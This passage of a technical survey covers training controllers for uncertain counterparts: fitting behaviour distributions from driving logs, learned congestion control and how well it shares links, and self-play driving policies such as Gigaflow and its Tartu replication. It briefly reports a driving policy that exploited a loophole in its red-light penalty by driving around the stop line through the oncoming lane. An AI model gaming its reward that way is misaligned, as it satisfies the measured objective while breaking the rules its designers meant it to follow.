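- Every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition a probability above some fixed minimum. Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for convergence in probability.
- The recorded situations reveal enough about ξ that no other distribution explains them equally well.
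- The transitions are independent draws from one source. A steady stream of data from one fixed controller also suffices for convergence in probability.

If the recordings contain too little information, the fit converges to a set of distributions that cannot be distinguished using the data. Fickinger and colleagues cannot determine how large this set is without further assumptions, and the convergence theorems do not give the number of transitions needed.

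With unlimited data, the method becomes ordinary system identification, and the policy trains on one set of parameters. Its spread can be misleading when there is little data, because it measures how much of the variation in the recordings a single value of ξ leaves unexplained, not how uncertain the designer should be about ξ. Even a short log can yield a spread of zero if it all comes from one driver. By contrast, the region in the average-case method of Fujinami and colleagues starts wide and narrows as evidence accumulates.

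For the merging car, the fitted distribution would contain mostly yielding and ordinary neighbors and very few blockers. But the theorem does not apply directly, because drivers do not share a single true ξ. The formula also treats each transition as an independent draw, even though a driver's habits stay roughly the same from moment to moment. A designer could fit each driver separately and then describe how the drivers differ, but that leaves less data for each one, and past attempts to calibrate simulated traffic this way led to excessive crashes.

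### Logs gathered under another controller

The recordings show how other drivers behaved toward the controller that was driving at the time. A new policy will act differently, which creates two problems.

The first is missing evidence, which also occurs with physical systems. Suppose half of all drivers yield when a car presses into the gap in front of them and the other half never do. The old controller pressed only when it detected the driver behind slowing down, which 80 percent of the yielding drivers did and 5 percent of the others. Drivers therefore yielded in about 94 percent of its attempts. If a new controller pressed in front of everyone, only 50 percent would yield. Recording whether the driver had slowed down would explain the discrepancy, but the log would still contain no attempts in front of drivers who had not slowed down. In the terms of Fickinger and colleagues, several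 distributions fit the log equally well, and more data from the old controller would not help to choose between them.

The second problem arises only with counterparts. Once drivers learn what to expect of a car, they can change how they treat it. The probabilities in the log then no longer hold, even for situations the log covers well.

The returns from the merging example show how this can go wrong in either direction. Suppose there are no blockers, and yielding and ordinary drivers are equally common. Pressing ahead is then the best policy if fewer than 20 percent of drivers are aggressive.

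| | Aggressive drivers in the log | Policy chosen from the log | Aggressive toward a car that presses | Actual return of pressing ahead | Actual return of slotting in behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers resent being pressed | 5% | Press ahead | 25% | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Drivers exploit hesitation | 30% | Slot in behind | 10% | 7.1 | 5.1 |

In both cases, the old controller always slotted in behind, so the log records how drivers treat a car that does that. In the first case, the designer expects a return of about 8 from pressing ahead and gets 4.3, but the shortfall will at least show up in new recordings. In the second case, the new car also slots in behind and other drivers go on exploiting it. Caution looks justified in each new log, so the designer never learns that a more assertive car would have earned 2 points more.

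Waymo's cars could encounter either effect after their driving style changed, because recordings from earlier years show how people treated the cars when they were more hesitant.

A company can learn how others respond to pressing only from recordings in which somebody presses. It could let a few cars press gently in places where a refusal is harmless, and fit the distribution to recordings from these cars and the rest. Brief trials would capture people's first reactions, but not how they behave after months of sharing the road with such cars. Until better evidence exists, the designer can narrow the ranges for behavior that the log covers, such as how closely people follow one another, and keep wide ranges for how they respond to being pressed. The designer can also change the controller in small steps and refit the distribution after each one. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a slight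 change in the situations covered by the data cannot suddenly make a distant distribution fit best. Their proof assumes that the system stays the same, so it does not rule out an abrupt change in how drivers react.

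## Congestion control trained for unknown numbers and kinds of senders

Most counterparts of a program that sends data over a network are also programs, and a simulator can run them much as they run in practice, whereas other drivers are hard to simulate faithfully. Researchers who study congestion control can therefore measure fairly directly how much performance a controller loses when it is trained for many kinds of counterpart.

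Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast to send data over a shared link. Each sender chooses its rate without seeing the others. Data travels in packets, and packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue. The receiver acknowledges each packet, so the sender can measure the round-trip time, from sending a packet to getting its acknowledgment, and work out which packets went missing. Most senders control their rate through a congestion window, the number of packets they may have in transit at once. If the window is too small, part of the link sits idle, but if it is too large, the queue grows for everybody, and the router discards packets once the queue's buffer is full.

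Most traffic uses TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable delivery. NewReno, a classic version, adds about one packet to its window per round trip until it loses a packet, then halves the window. Cubic, the default version on Linux, also grows its window until it loses packets, but along a different curve.

In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) trained senders for many networks and varied the physical conditions and the other senders in separate experiments. Training for a thousandfold range of link speeds reduced performance only slightly, while variation in the number and kind of other senders reduced it more.

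### How Remy designs a sender

The team used Remy, an automatic design tool that two of its members had built earlier. Remy produces a table of rules instead of a neural network. Each rule applies to a region of values of four signals, which the sender updates whenever an acknowledgment arrives:

- the average time between recent acknowledgments
- the same average over a much longer period
- the average time between the sending of recently acknowledged packets
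- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest one so far

A rule's action consists of three numbers: a multiplier m for the window, an increment b added to the result, and a minimum time between packets. The averages give the sender some memory, but the sender has no input for the speed of the link or how many others are using it.

The objective for each connection is

> log(throughput) − δ · log(delay),

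where the delay includes both travel time and queueing, and δ sets how much delay matters. Remy maximizes the sum over all connections, averaged over the training networks. Because of the logarithm, halving one connection's throughput is worthwhile only if it lets another's more than double, so the objective favors sharing.

In the slides for a talk about the study, Sivaraman and colleagues describe the search as follows:

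1. Start with a single rule that covers every state.
2. Adjust each rule's action to get the best result on the training networks.
3. Find the rule that the senders used most often.
4. Split it at the median of the signal values that occurred.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

In the example on the slides, the best single action multiplies the window by 0.90 and adds 4 packets. Repeating this action moves any window toward 40 packets and removes a tenth of the remaining difference each time. After one split, another region has a multiplier of 0.60 and an increment of 19, which moves the window toward 47.5 packets and removes four tenths of the difference at each step. Remy can therefore use a different gain, meaning the fraction of the difference removed per step, for each situation it distinguishes.

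The search usually stopped finding improvements within a year of processor time, or five days on the team's 80-core machine. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible protocol. For an upper bound, the team calculated how well an imaginary central scheduler would perform if it had full information about the network, gave every active sender a fair rate and never built a queue. On a 32-megabit link with two senders, Remy's protocol came within 5 percent of this bound on throughput and 10 percent on delay. The team ran all such tests in a different simulator from the one used in training, to reduce the chance that a protocol did well only because of quirks in the training simulator.

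### Wide ranges of physical conditions

In the link-speed experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues trained four protocols, each on a different range of speeds centered on 32 megabits per second. The narrowest range was 22 to 44 megabits per second, and the widest was 1 to 1,000. Each protocol trained on 100 speeds spaced logarithmically across its range. Every network had two senders that switched on and off at random, for about a second at a time.

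Between 22 and 44 megabits per second, the widest-range protocol came within 3 percent of the throughput of the one trained for exactly those speeds, but its queueing delay was 46 percent higher. The loss in score was modest because the objective counts total delay, including 150 milliseconds of unavoidable round-trip travel time. The narrower protocol's performance deteriorated outside its range, while the widest-range protocol matched or outperformed Cubic at every speed from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second, though it took much longer to compute.

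Training needed even less variation in round-trip time. A protocol trained at exactly 150 milliseconds did well from 50 to 250 but failed badly below 50. One trained on 145 to 155 milliseconds did about as well from 1 to 300 as one trained on 50 to 250. With only one round-trip time, the search may never have reached the signal values that occur on shorter paths, and so never improved the rules for them. The racing drones also needed only a little randomization to fly reliably.

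The protocols also performed well after training on a simplified version of the network's layout. On a path with two consecutive congested links, a protocol trained with only one congested link averaged 17 percent less throughput than a protocol trained with both. It still got about seven times as much throughput as Cubic.

### Between 1 and 100 senders

In the next experiment, the link always carried 15 megabits per second with a 150-millisecond round trip, and only the number of senders changed. The team trained five protocols, one each for up to 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 senders, and tested each protocol with every number of senders from 1 to 100.

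The protocol for up to 100 senders came close to the central scheduler over most of the range but lost throughput when few senders were present, though Sivaraman and colleagues give no percentage for the loss. The protocol for up to 2 senders failed with 100. It built up very long queues when the buffer was unlimited. When the buffer was finite, it lost so many packets that retransmissions outnumbered first-time transmissions, much like the congestion collapse that led engineers to develop TCP's congestion control in the 1980s.

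Sivaraman and colleagues explain that senders must claim spare capacity slowly when there are many of them and quickly when there are few. Arithmetic for this link shows how much these demands differ. With packets of 1,500 bytes, the link carries 1,250 packets per second, so about 188 packets in transit (the bandwidth-delay product) fill it without a queue. The last column gives the queue that results if the link is already full but every sender wrongly detects spare capacity at the same moment and adds 10 packets.

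| Active senders | Fair window for each (packets) | Added queueing delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 8 ms |
| 2 | 94 | 16 ms |
| 10 | 19 | 80 ms |
| 100 | 2 | 800 ms |

A window increase that is harmless for a lone sender delays packets by most of a second when 100 senders do the same. Similarly, N controllers correcting the same error overshoot unless each has a low gain. But a lone sender that adds only one packet per round trip takes 28 seconds to fill the link from an empty window. Senders in this experiment were on for about one second at a time, so most would have finished long before the link was full.

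A thousandfold range of link speeds also calls for very different windows, yet training for it reduced performance much less, probably because a sender can infer the speed. If there are never more than two senders, the spacing of acknowledgments is a good guide to how fast the link is. The number of senders is harder to infer. Suppose a sender gets 1.5 megabits per second. It could be one of two senders on a 3-megabit link or one of ten on a 15-megabit link. If another sender stops, it should double its rate in the first case and raise it by only 11 percent in the second. Remy's protocols had to choose how to respond without being told which case they were in.

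The way the team drew the number of senders may have added to the loss. The text describes the widest range as 1 to 100, but the paper's list of training settings gives the number as 100, with each sender on about half the time. If the list is accurate, about 50 senders were typically active, and fewer than 35 were active only about a thousandth of the time. The protocol would then have performed poorly with a few senders because it had hardly ever been trained with so few. Even if the team drew the number evenly from 1 to 100, only a tenth of the networks would have had 10 senders or fewer, compared with about half under the logarithmic spacing used for link speeds. Repeating the experiment with logarithmic spacing would show how much of the loss comes from the conflict between performing well with few senders and with many. The two-sender protocol's failure among 100 senders does not depend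 on how the number was drawn.

### Training against TCP

A new protocol normally has to share links with older ones because the whole internet can't switch at once. Sivaraman and colleagues measured how much performance a protocol loses by preparing for this. They trained one protocol only with copies of itself, and a second with a copy of itself half of the time and a sender similar to NewReno the other half. The link ran at 9 to 11 megabits per second in training and 10 in the tests, where the buffer could hold up to 200 milliseconds of queue.

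| | Two senders of the same kind | One sender against NewReno |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only with copies | Short queue | NewReno squeezes it out |
| Trained partly against TCP | Same throughput, more than twice the queueing delay | 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the other protocol |

Training against TCP made the protocol more aggressive in isolation. Two copies kept more packets in the queue than necessary, without gaining throughput. Against NewReno, the same protocol got its fair share of the link, and both senders had shorter queues. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that the protocols trained with and without TCP don't differ simply in how aggressive they are.

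The direction of the change makes sense given what a sender stands to lose. NewReno keeps filling the queue until it loses a packet, so a sender that backs off whenever the queue grows soon loses its share of the link to NewReno. At δ = 1, halving the throughput lowers the objective as much as doubling the delay, so a sender often does better by accepting a longer queue than by yielding. Pushing too far mostly brings a sender more delay and retransmissions, whereas in the drone race it could forfeit all later reward. A tough counterpart can therefore make a policy either bolder or more cautious, depending on whether the training objective penalizes yielding or pushing more heavily.

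The extra queue among copies of the protocol is still a drawback of training it for a wider range of senders. The queue probably forms because the protocol's four signals do not identify the other sender well enough for it to send less aggressively when TCP is absent.

### Senders with different aims

Counterparts can also differ in their goals. Sivaraman and colleagues trained two kinds of sender for the same link. For one, δ was 0.1, so doubling its throughput made up for a thousandfold increase in delay. For the other, δ was 10, so doubling its throughput made up for only a 7 percent increase. They trained each kind separately and then both together, with up to two senders of each kind on the link.

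When delay-sensitive and throughput-sensitive senders that had been trained separately shared a link, the delay-sensitive ones had much longer delays than among their own kind. After joint training, the delay-sensitive senders had lower delay and higher throughput, while the throughput-sensitive ones had lower throughput. The team had suspected that the two kinds could not both meet their goals, because packets in the same queue wait equally long. They could coexist because they switched on and off at different times.

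The throughput-sensitive sender also lost throughput when it shared the link only with senders of its own kind. Like the protocol trained against TCP, it behaved as if an absent counterpart might be present, but in this case that made it gentler. Joint training hardly changed how the delay-sensitive sender performed among its own kind.

These small experiments ran in simulation on simple networks. Each varied only one condition widely, so they do not show whether a single protocol could handle wide ranges of speed, number and kind of sender together. The results also depend on Remy, and Sivaraman and colleagues note in their slides that better learners might overturn the negative ones. This applies particularly to the performance lost by preparing for different numbers and kinds of sender, since a learner with more memory might infer what Remy's senders couldn't.

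### Learned senders trained alone or among copies

Most later controllers use neural networks. One of them, Aurora, introduced in 2019, trained on links with a wide range of speeds and delays, but without counterparts, as the only sender on each link. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and packet loss, but takes no account of other senders. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran several Aurora senders on an 80-megabit link and found that one left no bandwidth for the others.

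Liao and colleagues built Astraea to correct this. They trained it through self-play, with two to five copies of the same policy sharing a link. They also varied the link speed from 40 to 160 megabits per second, the round-trip time from 10 to 140 milliseconds, and the buffer from 0.1 to 16 times the standard size. The reward falls when the senders' throughputs differ. During training, the learning algorithm has information about all the senders, but each copy of the policy acts only on its own measurements, so it can be deployed without that information.

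In the team's own tests, Astraea senders got almost equal shares, scoring 0.991 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all senders get the same throughput and 1/n when one of n senders takes everything. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, tested Astraea independently on an emulated network, where real software sends packets over artificial links. Two Astraea senders shared well under the conditions they had trained for, but less evenly at round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds. With four senders at 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept much of the link. Even at 20 milliseconds, four senders did not always reach equal shares. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the original results looked better because the published configuration included fair queueing, in which the router divides the link among senders.

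### Sharing a link with Cubic

The same study paired each controller with one Cubic sender on a 100-megabit link. It covered Astraea and three other learning-based controllers:

- Orca, in which a neural network periodically adjusts Cubic's window
- Sage, which learned from recordings of existing controllers, including recordings of how they shared a link with Cubic
- Vivace, which keeps testing slightly different rates and moves toward the better one

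For comparison, the team included BBRv3, a hand-designed controller that uses estimates of the link's capacity and shortest round-trip time to set its rate. The table lists each controller's share when Cubic started first. Buffer sizes are multiples of the bandwidth-delay product.

| | Buffer 0.2 | Buffer 1 | Buffer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Far more than Cubic | Closer to even | Usually much less than Cubic |
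| Sage | Usually more than Cubic, but highly variable | Much less | Much less |
| Astraea | Close to even in most tests | Less, and almost nothing at the longest round trips | Almost nothing above 60 ms |
| Vivace | Much less | Much less | Much less |
| BBRv3 | Far more | Far more | Closer to even at long round trips |

Astraea's results are the most useful here because many of these tests fell within the physical ranges it had trained on. At a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds with a large buffer, for example, only the counterpart was new. Astraea had trained with copies of itself, which also back off to shorten the queue when delay rises. Cubic keeps filling the queue even as delay rises, so Astraea keeps backing off until it has almost no bandwidth, much as Remy's protocol did when it had trained only with copies of itself.

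With a small buffer, the queue never grows long enough to make Astraea back off. When a growing number of Cubic senders joined a link with a 30-millisecond round trip and a small buffer, Astraea got at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic sender. It took too little or too much depending on the buffer's size, which a sender cannot measure directly. Liao and colleagues had varied the buffer widely in training, but only with copies of Astraea sharing the link. Varying the physical conditions therefore did not prepare the policy for how those conditions change the behavior of a different kind of sender.

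Although Sage had trained on examples of sharing with Cubic, it did not share evenly. With medium and large buffers, it gave up most of the link to a single Cubic sender but became more aggressive as more Cubic senders joined. Mazilu and colleagues suspect this is because its training recordings contained at most two Cubic senders. If they are right, a controller trained against the right kind of counterpart can still share poorly when the number of counterparts differs from that in training.

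Orca's share also depended on which sender started first. With a medium buffer and a 100-millisecond round trip, it converged to a fair share when Cubic was already sending, but took over the link when it started first. Orca bases its decisions on the shortest round-trip time and highest throughput it has measured, which depend on the other senders' behavior as well as the link's properties. It measures both correctly if it starts on an empty link, but if it joins a busy one, it measures neither correctly and aims too low.

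Mazilu and colleagues call a controller friendly if it takes no more bandwidth than Cubic. Vivace was friendly by that standard in every test, even though it often got very little of the link's bandwidth. A starved sender would therefore score well on friendliness alone, just as a timid merging car can score well on a collision count.

Low throughput for Cubic isn't always evidence of harm either. In *Fair-Aurora*, a student course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) found that Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput. Yet Cubic lost on average only 24 percent of the throughput it had alone, so it must have done poorly on many of these links anyway. They then trained Aurora with a penalty for exceeding its fair share and chose the penalty's size by testing it against an unmodified Aurora. This version got 13 times Cubic's throughput. A version with a heavier penalty for packet loss got 5.2 times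 Cubic's throughput, and the average reduction in Cubic's throughput fell to 12 percent. The evidence is weak because they used a simple simulator and trained each version only once, but it fits the pattern that fairness tuned against one kind of sender may not carry over to another.

### When the link itself changes

The learned controllers also had trouble when network conditions changed during a run. Mazilu and colleagues put a single sender on a link and, every ten seconds, drew a new link speed between 1 and 100 megabits per second and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Cubic used the capacity best, and BBRv3 came close. Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum, and Sage did worst. Astraea had trained on many speeds and round-trip times, but these stayed fixed within each episode. Its baseline is the shortest round-trip time so far, so when the path becomes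 longer, it treats the increase as congestion and slows down.

*CCLab* seems to give the opposite result. In it, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to vary the link speed in ways that hurt a particular controller, within limits on how abruptly the speed could change. Orca lost 12 percent of its link use and Canopy, a related learned controller, lost 7 percent, compared with 17 to 30 percent for four hand-designed controllers. But the links in this study had a fixed travel time, so a remembered minimum round-trip time stayed valid, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

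The largest loss, 30 percent, was for TCP LP, which engineers designed to give way to other traffic. The adversary's changes in speed repeatedly triggered its early response to congestion, so it left capacity unused. When Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on the adversary's link speeds, its use of the link under such conditions rose from 85.5 to 91.7 percent, and its performance on ordinary links changed by less than 1 percent. As in the 2014 experiments, training for a wider range of physical conditions sacrificed little performance. The researchers did not test how the retrained version shares a link.

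### Telling a competitor from a slower link

A sender that could recognize its counterparts would not need one compromise for all of them. Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, show why this is difficult. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini choose the congestion window in a simulated network, based on recent windows, round-trip times, throughput and retransmissions. Three such senders moved toward equal shares, but when BBR replaced one of them, it dominated the other two.

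Round-trip time rises and throughput falls both when a new competitor arrives and when the link slows down. A sender should reduce its window on a slower link but maintain it against an aggressive competitor. Qin and colleagues changed the model's instructions so that it would sharply increase its window if other senders appeared to be crowding it out. On one set of recorded link speeds, the largest of the three shares fell from 66 to 50 percent, while the average round-trip time rose by less than 1 percent. They warn that a sender that did this whenever its throughput seemed low would lose its delay advantage under normal conditions.

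That change works as a probe because the sender can learn things from its effect that it could not learn by observation alone. A larger window mainly lengthens the queue if the link has slowed down, but it may win back some capacity if a competitor has taken it. Vivace also learns by varying its rate, but its reward favors yielding to Cubic, so what it learns does not protect its share.

Another approach is to estimate how much of the link a sender already occupies. Mazilu and colleagues describe Jury, a newer controller whose neural network receives only changes in round-trip time and packet loss, with no measure of throughput or link speed. The network returns a range of possible adjustments, and a separate step uses the estimate of the sender's share to pick one. Jury's developers report that it remains fair far outside its training range. Mazilu and colleagues could not test it because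 its code was not public.

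## Driving policies trained among randomized drivers

Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with and without variation in the other drivers, so their results show fairly directly what the variation gained and what it cost. Their simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, in which the gap that a driver wants to the car ahead is usually

> s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(ab)).

As before, v is the speed, T is the time gap and a is the maximum acceleration. s₀ is a minimum distance, Δv is the closing speed and b is the maximum braking. The team varied seven parameters, and the last two in this table govern lane changes.

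| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred time gap (s) | 1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 8.33 | 7.33–9.33 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 2.6 | 1.8–3.4 |
| Maximum braking (m/s²) | 4.5 | 3.5–5.5 |
| Exponent δ, which sets how acceleration fades near top speed | 4 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Eagerness to change lanes for speed | 1 | 0–100 |
| Assertiveness setting for lane changes | 1 | 1–5 |

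Each driver got its own parameter values on entering the road. The team drew them from bell curves centered on the middle of each range, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range's width, so about two thirds of the drivers fell within the middle third. The default is the middle of the range for the five car-following parameters but lies at or near the lower end for the two lane-changing parameters, so all but about one driver in 600 were more inclined to change lanes for speed than the default driver.

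### Merging among identical and varied drivers

The next table gives success rates over 1,000 merging episodes, with the average reward in parentheses. LimSim is the simulator whose vehicles plan their own trajectories.

| Tested in | Trained in default traffic | Trained in LimSim traffic | Trained in randomized traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 98.5% (0.0058) | 76.4% (0.0002) | 91.6% (−0.0018) |
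| LimSim traffic | 95.2% (0.0029) | 97.5% (0.0055) | 98.2% (−0.0069) |
| Randomized traffic | 56.0% (−0.0089) | 66.7% (−0.0065) | 99.3% (0.0057) |

A specialist here is a policy tested in the same traffic it trained in. In LimSim, the randomized policy collided slightly less often than the specialist but earned less reward. In default traffic, it did worse than the specialist on both measures.

The randomized policy collided in 8.4 percent of episodes in default traffic, compared with 0.7 percent among varied drivers. This is surprising because every driver in default traffic has the central value of each car-following range. One possible reason is that the team drew each driver's values separately, so training included many drivers close to the default but hardly ever a road on which all drivers were alike. When every car has the same top speed, a gap that is too short tends to stay too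 short, whereas among varied drivers it may soon widen. A designer could include both uniform and varied traffic in training by first drawing how much the drivers in a scene differ, including not at all, and then drawing each driver's values.

Varying top speed mattered most. When the team held it at its default and varied everything else, success in randomized traffic fell from 99.3 to 65.0 percent, not far above the 56.0 percent of the policy trained without any variation. Holding any one of the other parameters fixed left success at 92.5 percent or more. If one driver's top speed is 2 meters per second higher than another's, the distance between them can change by 20 meters in ten seconds. By comparison, the range of time gaps changes the wanted gap, s*, by about 8 meters at the default speed. A policy trained among drivers with equal top speeds gets little practice in predicting where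 a gap will be when the car reaches it.

In the same tests, all five policies with one parameter held fixed got a higher reward in LimSim than the fully randomized policy's −0.0069, although they collided more often. This suggests that each additional source of variation lowered the reward. But the paper also gives the fully randomized policy's reward as −0.0001, and if that figure is right, only the policy with a fixed top speed got a higher reward.

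### Speed and collisions on the freeway

On a straight, two-lane, 1,000-meter freeway, the policy also chose when to change lanes. The team trained it at the lowest traffic density, then tested it in LimSim traffic of increasing density.

| New cars per second | Default training: success | Average speed (m/s) | Randomized training: success | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 98.9% | 16.39 | 99.9% | 15.83 |
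| 0.18 | 93.9% | 15.89 | 99.8% | 15.42 |
| 0.20 | 66.5% | 15.77 | 99.9% | 15.17 |

Randomization lowered the policy's speed by 3 to 4 percent, which added about two seconds over the length of the road. In the densest traffic, the faster policy crashed in a third of its episodes. The randomized policy was hardly timid, since it averaged well above 8.9 meters per second, the approximate speed assumed in the reward for the car ahead. At the lowest density, its reward was 202, compared with 209 for the specialist trained in LimSim and 187 for the policy trained in default traffic. On the freeway, at least, training among widely varied drivers made the policy much safer and only slightly slower.

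Varying only some of the parameters could be worse than varying none. With top speed held fixed and the other six parameters varied, the freeway policy scored 150 in LimSim, less than the policy trained without randomization. Holding the eagerness to change lanes fixed instead gave 157. Lin and colleagues do not explain either result, and they report only one trained policy for each setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

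They also compared only one width for each range with no variation, so the experiment can't show whether half the width would have kept the safety and recovered the speed. The success rates and rewards don't show whether the braking behind a merging car grows along the line of cars, which is the question of string stability.

*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) varies more driver parameters in the same traffic simulator. Its 34 parameters include imperfect driving and a tendency to overlook others at junctions, and it also adds sudden braking by cars ahead. But each simulated driver follows fixed formulas and does not learn to deal with the policy being trained.

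### Gigaflow and caution as an input

Self-play replaces these formulas with copies of the policy. *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, introduced Gigaflow, a simulator and training method in which a single policy controls all the moving road users, each from its own point of view. The agents have different destinations, sizes, and steering and acceleration abilities. They also have different reward weights, so the penalty for a collision is large for some agents and almost zero for others. The policy receives each agent's own weights and abilities as inputs when controlling it.

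Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, rebuilt the method for the city of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. In their version, training repeats these steps:

1. Place 32 agents, from bicycles to buses, in a square of the city map 200 meters wide.
2. Give each agent up to eight waypoints to reach, and draw its reward weights at random.
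3. Let the policy drive all of them for 20 to 40 seconds, with each agent's own weights among its inputs.
4. Update the one network from the experience of all the agents.

An agent receives a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. The penalty for colliding with another vehicle at speed v is C·(1 + 0.1v), where C is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At 10 meters per second, the penalty is 0.1 if C is 0.05, which is less than half the reward for a waypoint. If C is 1, the penalty is 2, which equals the reward for all eight waypoints. If C is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the agent's episode, so it loses any reward it could still have earned.

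Without C as an input, the network would have to find one way of driving that suited all these agents on average. With C as an input, it can drive recklessly for one agent and carefully for another. The objective becomes

> choose π to maximize the average of J(π, w, ξ), where π receives w but not ξ,

with w standing for the agent's own weights and ξ for everyone else's. Caution then becomes a setting that the designer can choose after training. This is how conditioning can remedy conservatism. A designer can include very cautious agents in training without making the deployed car equally cautious, and can adjust the car later without training it again.

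Gigaflow's results were strong. Sisask and colleagues report that in a long test among copies of itself, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between collisions or departures from the road. On three sets of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. In scenes taken from recorded Waymo data, where the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, it scored 99.16 on a combined measure devised for Gigaflow, while the recorded human driving scored at most 99.07. The long test is weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar drivers, since every other driver had the same network. The CARLA and Waymo tests are better evidence because Gigaflow had not trained with their traffic.

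### The Tartu replication and its failures

Sisask and colleagues' better policy scored 29, 17 and 23 on the same three sets of CARLA routes. The replication differed from Gigaflow in several ways, so these scores don't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong. Its networks were a tenth the size, it trained on a map of Tartu instead of CARLA's maps, and it had no reward for stopping at stop signs. The team also found conflicting claims in the Gigaflow paper about the reward at stop lines, so they couldn't be sure they had copied it correctly.

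The policy lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. Collisions explain little of the gap. Across all three sets of routes, run three times each, the policy was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, a record broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected, about 84 percent occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. The rest came from a loophole in the training penalty, which applied only to crossing the stop line. That line spans only the lane entering the junction, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane.

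Some of the failures to finish arose from the policy's training partners. The policy would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. It and the approaching vehicle would brake in time, but then neither would move. CARLA's scripted drivers do not back up or make room. Driverless cars can also get stuck this way in real traffic. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on others to cooperate, which is a natural result of training among copies of itself that do.

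The policy also learned its own rules about who goes first. The team set up 63 encounters in which one vehicle came from a side road marked with a give-way line. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59 percent of cases. Hiding the line changed the outcome in only one case. This convention works as well as the legal one when every vehicle runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

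These policies ran with every penalty weight at the maximum used in training, so they were as cautious as the settings allowed. Even so, in the scenes from Waymo data, the better policy made 62 percent more progress along the route than the recorded human drivers.

### How much the caution setting changed behavior

The team also checked whether the weights had the intended effect by comparing how agents with different settings behaved during the last tenth of training. Agents with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often. Above a weight of 0.25, which covers three quarters of the range, the setting made no difference, and all agents avoided the road edge equally well. A wide range of reward weights does not guarantee varied behavior, so a designer who wants varied counterparts has to measure how they drive.

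The collision weight had a clearer effect at its lower end. Pairs in which both agents had a weight below 0.1 made up 1 percent of the pairs on the road but accounted for 8 percent of collisions. At least one agent had such a weight in 49 percent of collisions, compared with the 19 percent expected by chance. Pairs with at least one of these reckless agents therefore collided about four times as often as other pairs.

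When one agent was reckless, the other's setting made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. If so, making a car more cautious would reduce the risk it poses to other people more than the risk it faces from them.

The Tartu team also varied conditions that the agents could not observe during training. Friction ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, and the effects of steering and acceleration commands varied by up to 10 percent in either direction. Gigaflow, by contrast, gives its policy similar information about its vehicle. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the Tartu team's policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Varying the other drivers evidently did not make up for a lack of variation in the vehicle itself.

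### Mixing copies with other kinds of driver

If copies of one network learn to depend on one another, an obvious remedy is to add drivers that the network does not control. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) does this, in work from Applied Intuition, a company that makes simulation software for vehicles. Some of the added drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may switch modes partway through an episode. Others use a planner that compares several possible paths. The scenes also include parked and crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who cross without warning. As in Gigaflow, each learned agent has random reward weights and vehicle abilities, which it receives as inputs.

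*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, tests self-play against simpler training for a driving policy called DriveRL. The policy normally learns to drive one car among vehicles that replay recorded human driving or follow the Intelligent Driver Model. In the self-play version, it also controls up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The next table compares these methods on val14, a standard set of test scenes from the nuPlan driving data, in the mode where the surrounding vehicles react.

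| Policy | Other moving vehicles in training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Copies | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Copies and rule-based drivers | 94.19 |
| DriveRL | Replayed and rule-based drivers | 94.25 |
| DriveRL with self-play | Copies, replayed and rule-based drivers | 93.92 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. For CaRL, another learned policy, Wu and colleagues list a score of 90.60 on this test and the Xiaomi team lists 93.12, a gap several times larger than the spread in the table. Even if TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow were reliable, it would not isolate the effect of mixed counterparts, because TerraZero also trained on real maps, with more kinds of obstacle and more detailed vehicle models. TerraZero caused slightly fewer collisions than Gigaflow and made slightly less progress.

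The comparison within *DriveZero* is cleaner. Over three sets of scenes, each with reactive and non-reactive traffic, DriveRL averaged 93.01 and its self-play version 93.11. Self-play did better on some sets and worse on others. The two versions trained for different numbers of updates and on different numbers of simulated scenes, and *DriveZero* reports the best checkpoint from each run. Still, the results show no sign of a consistent gain from self-play.

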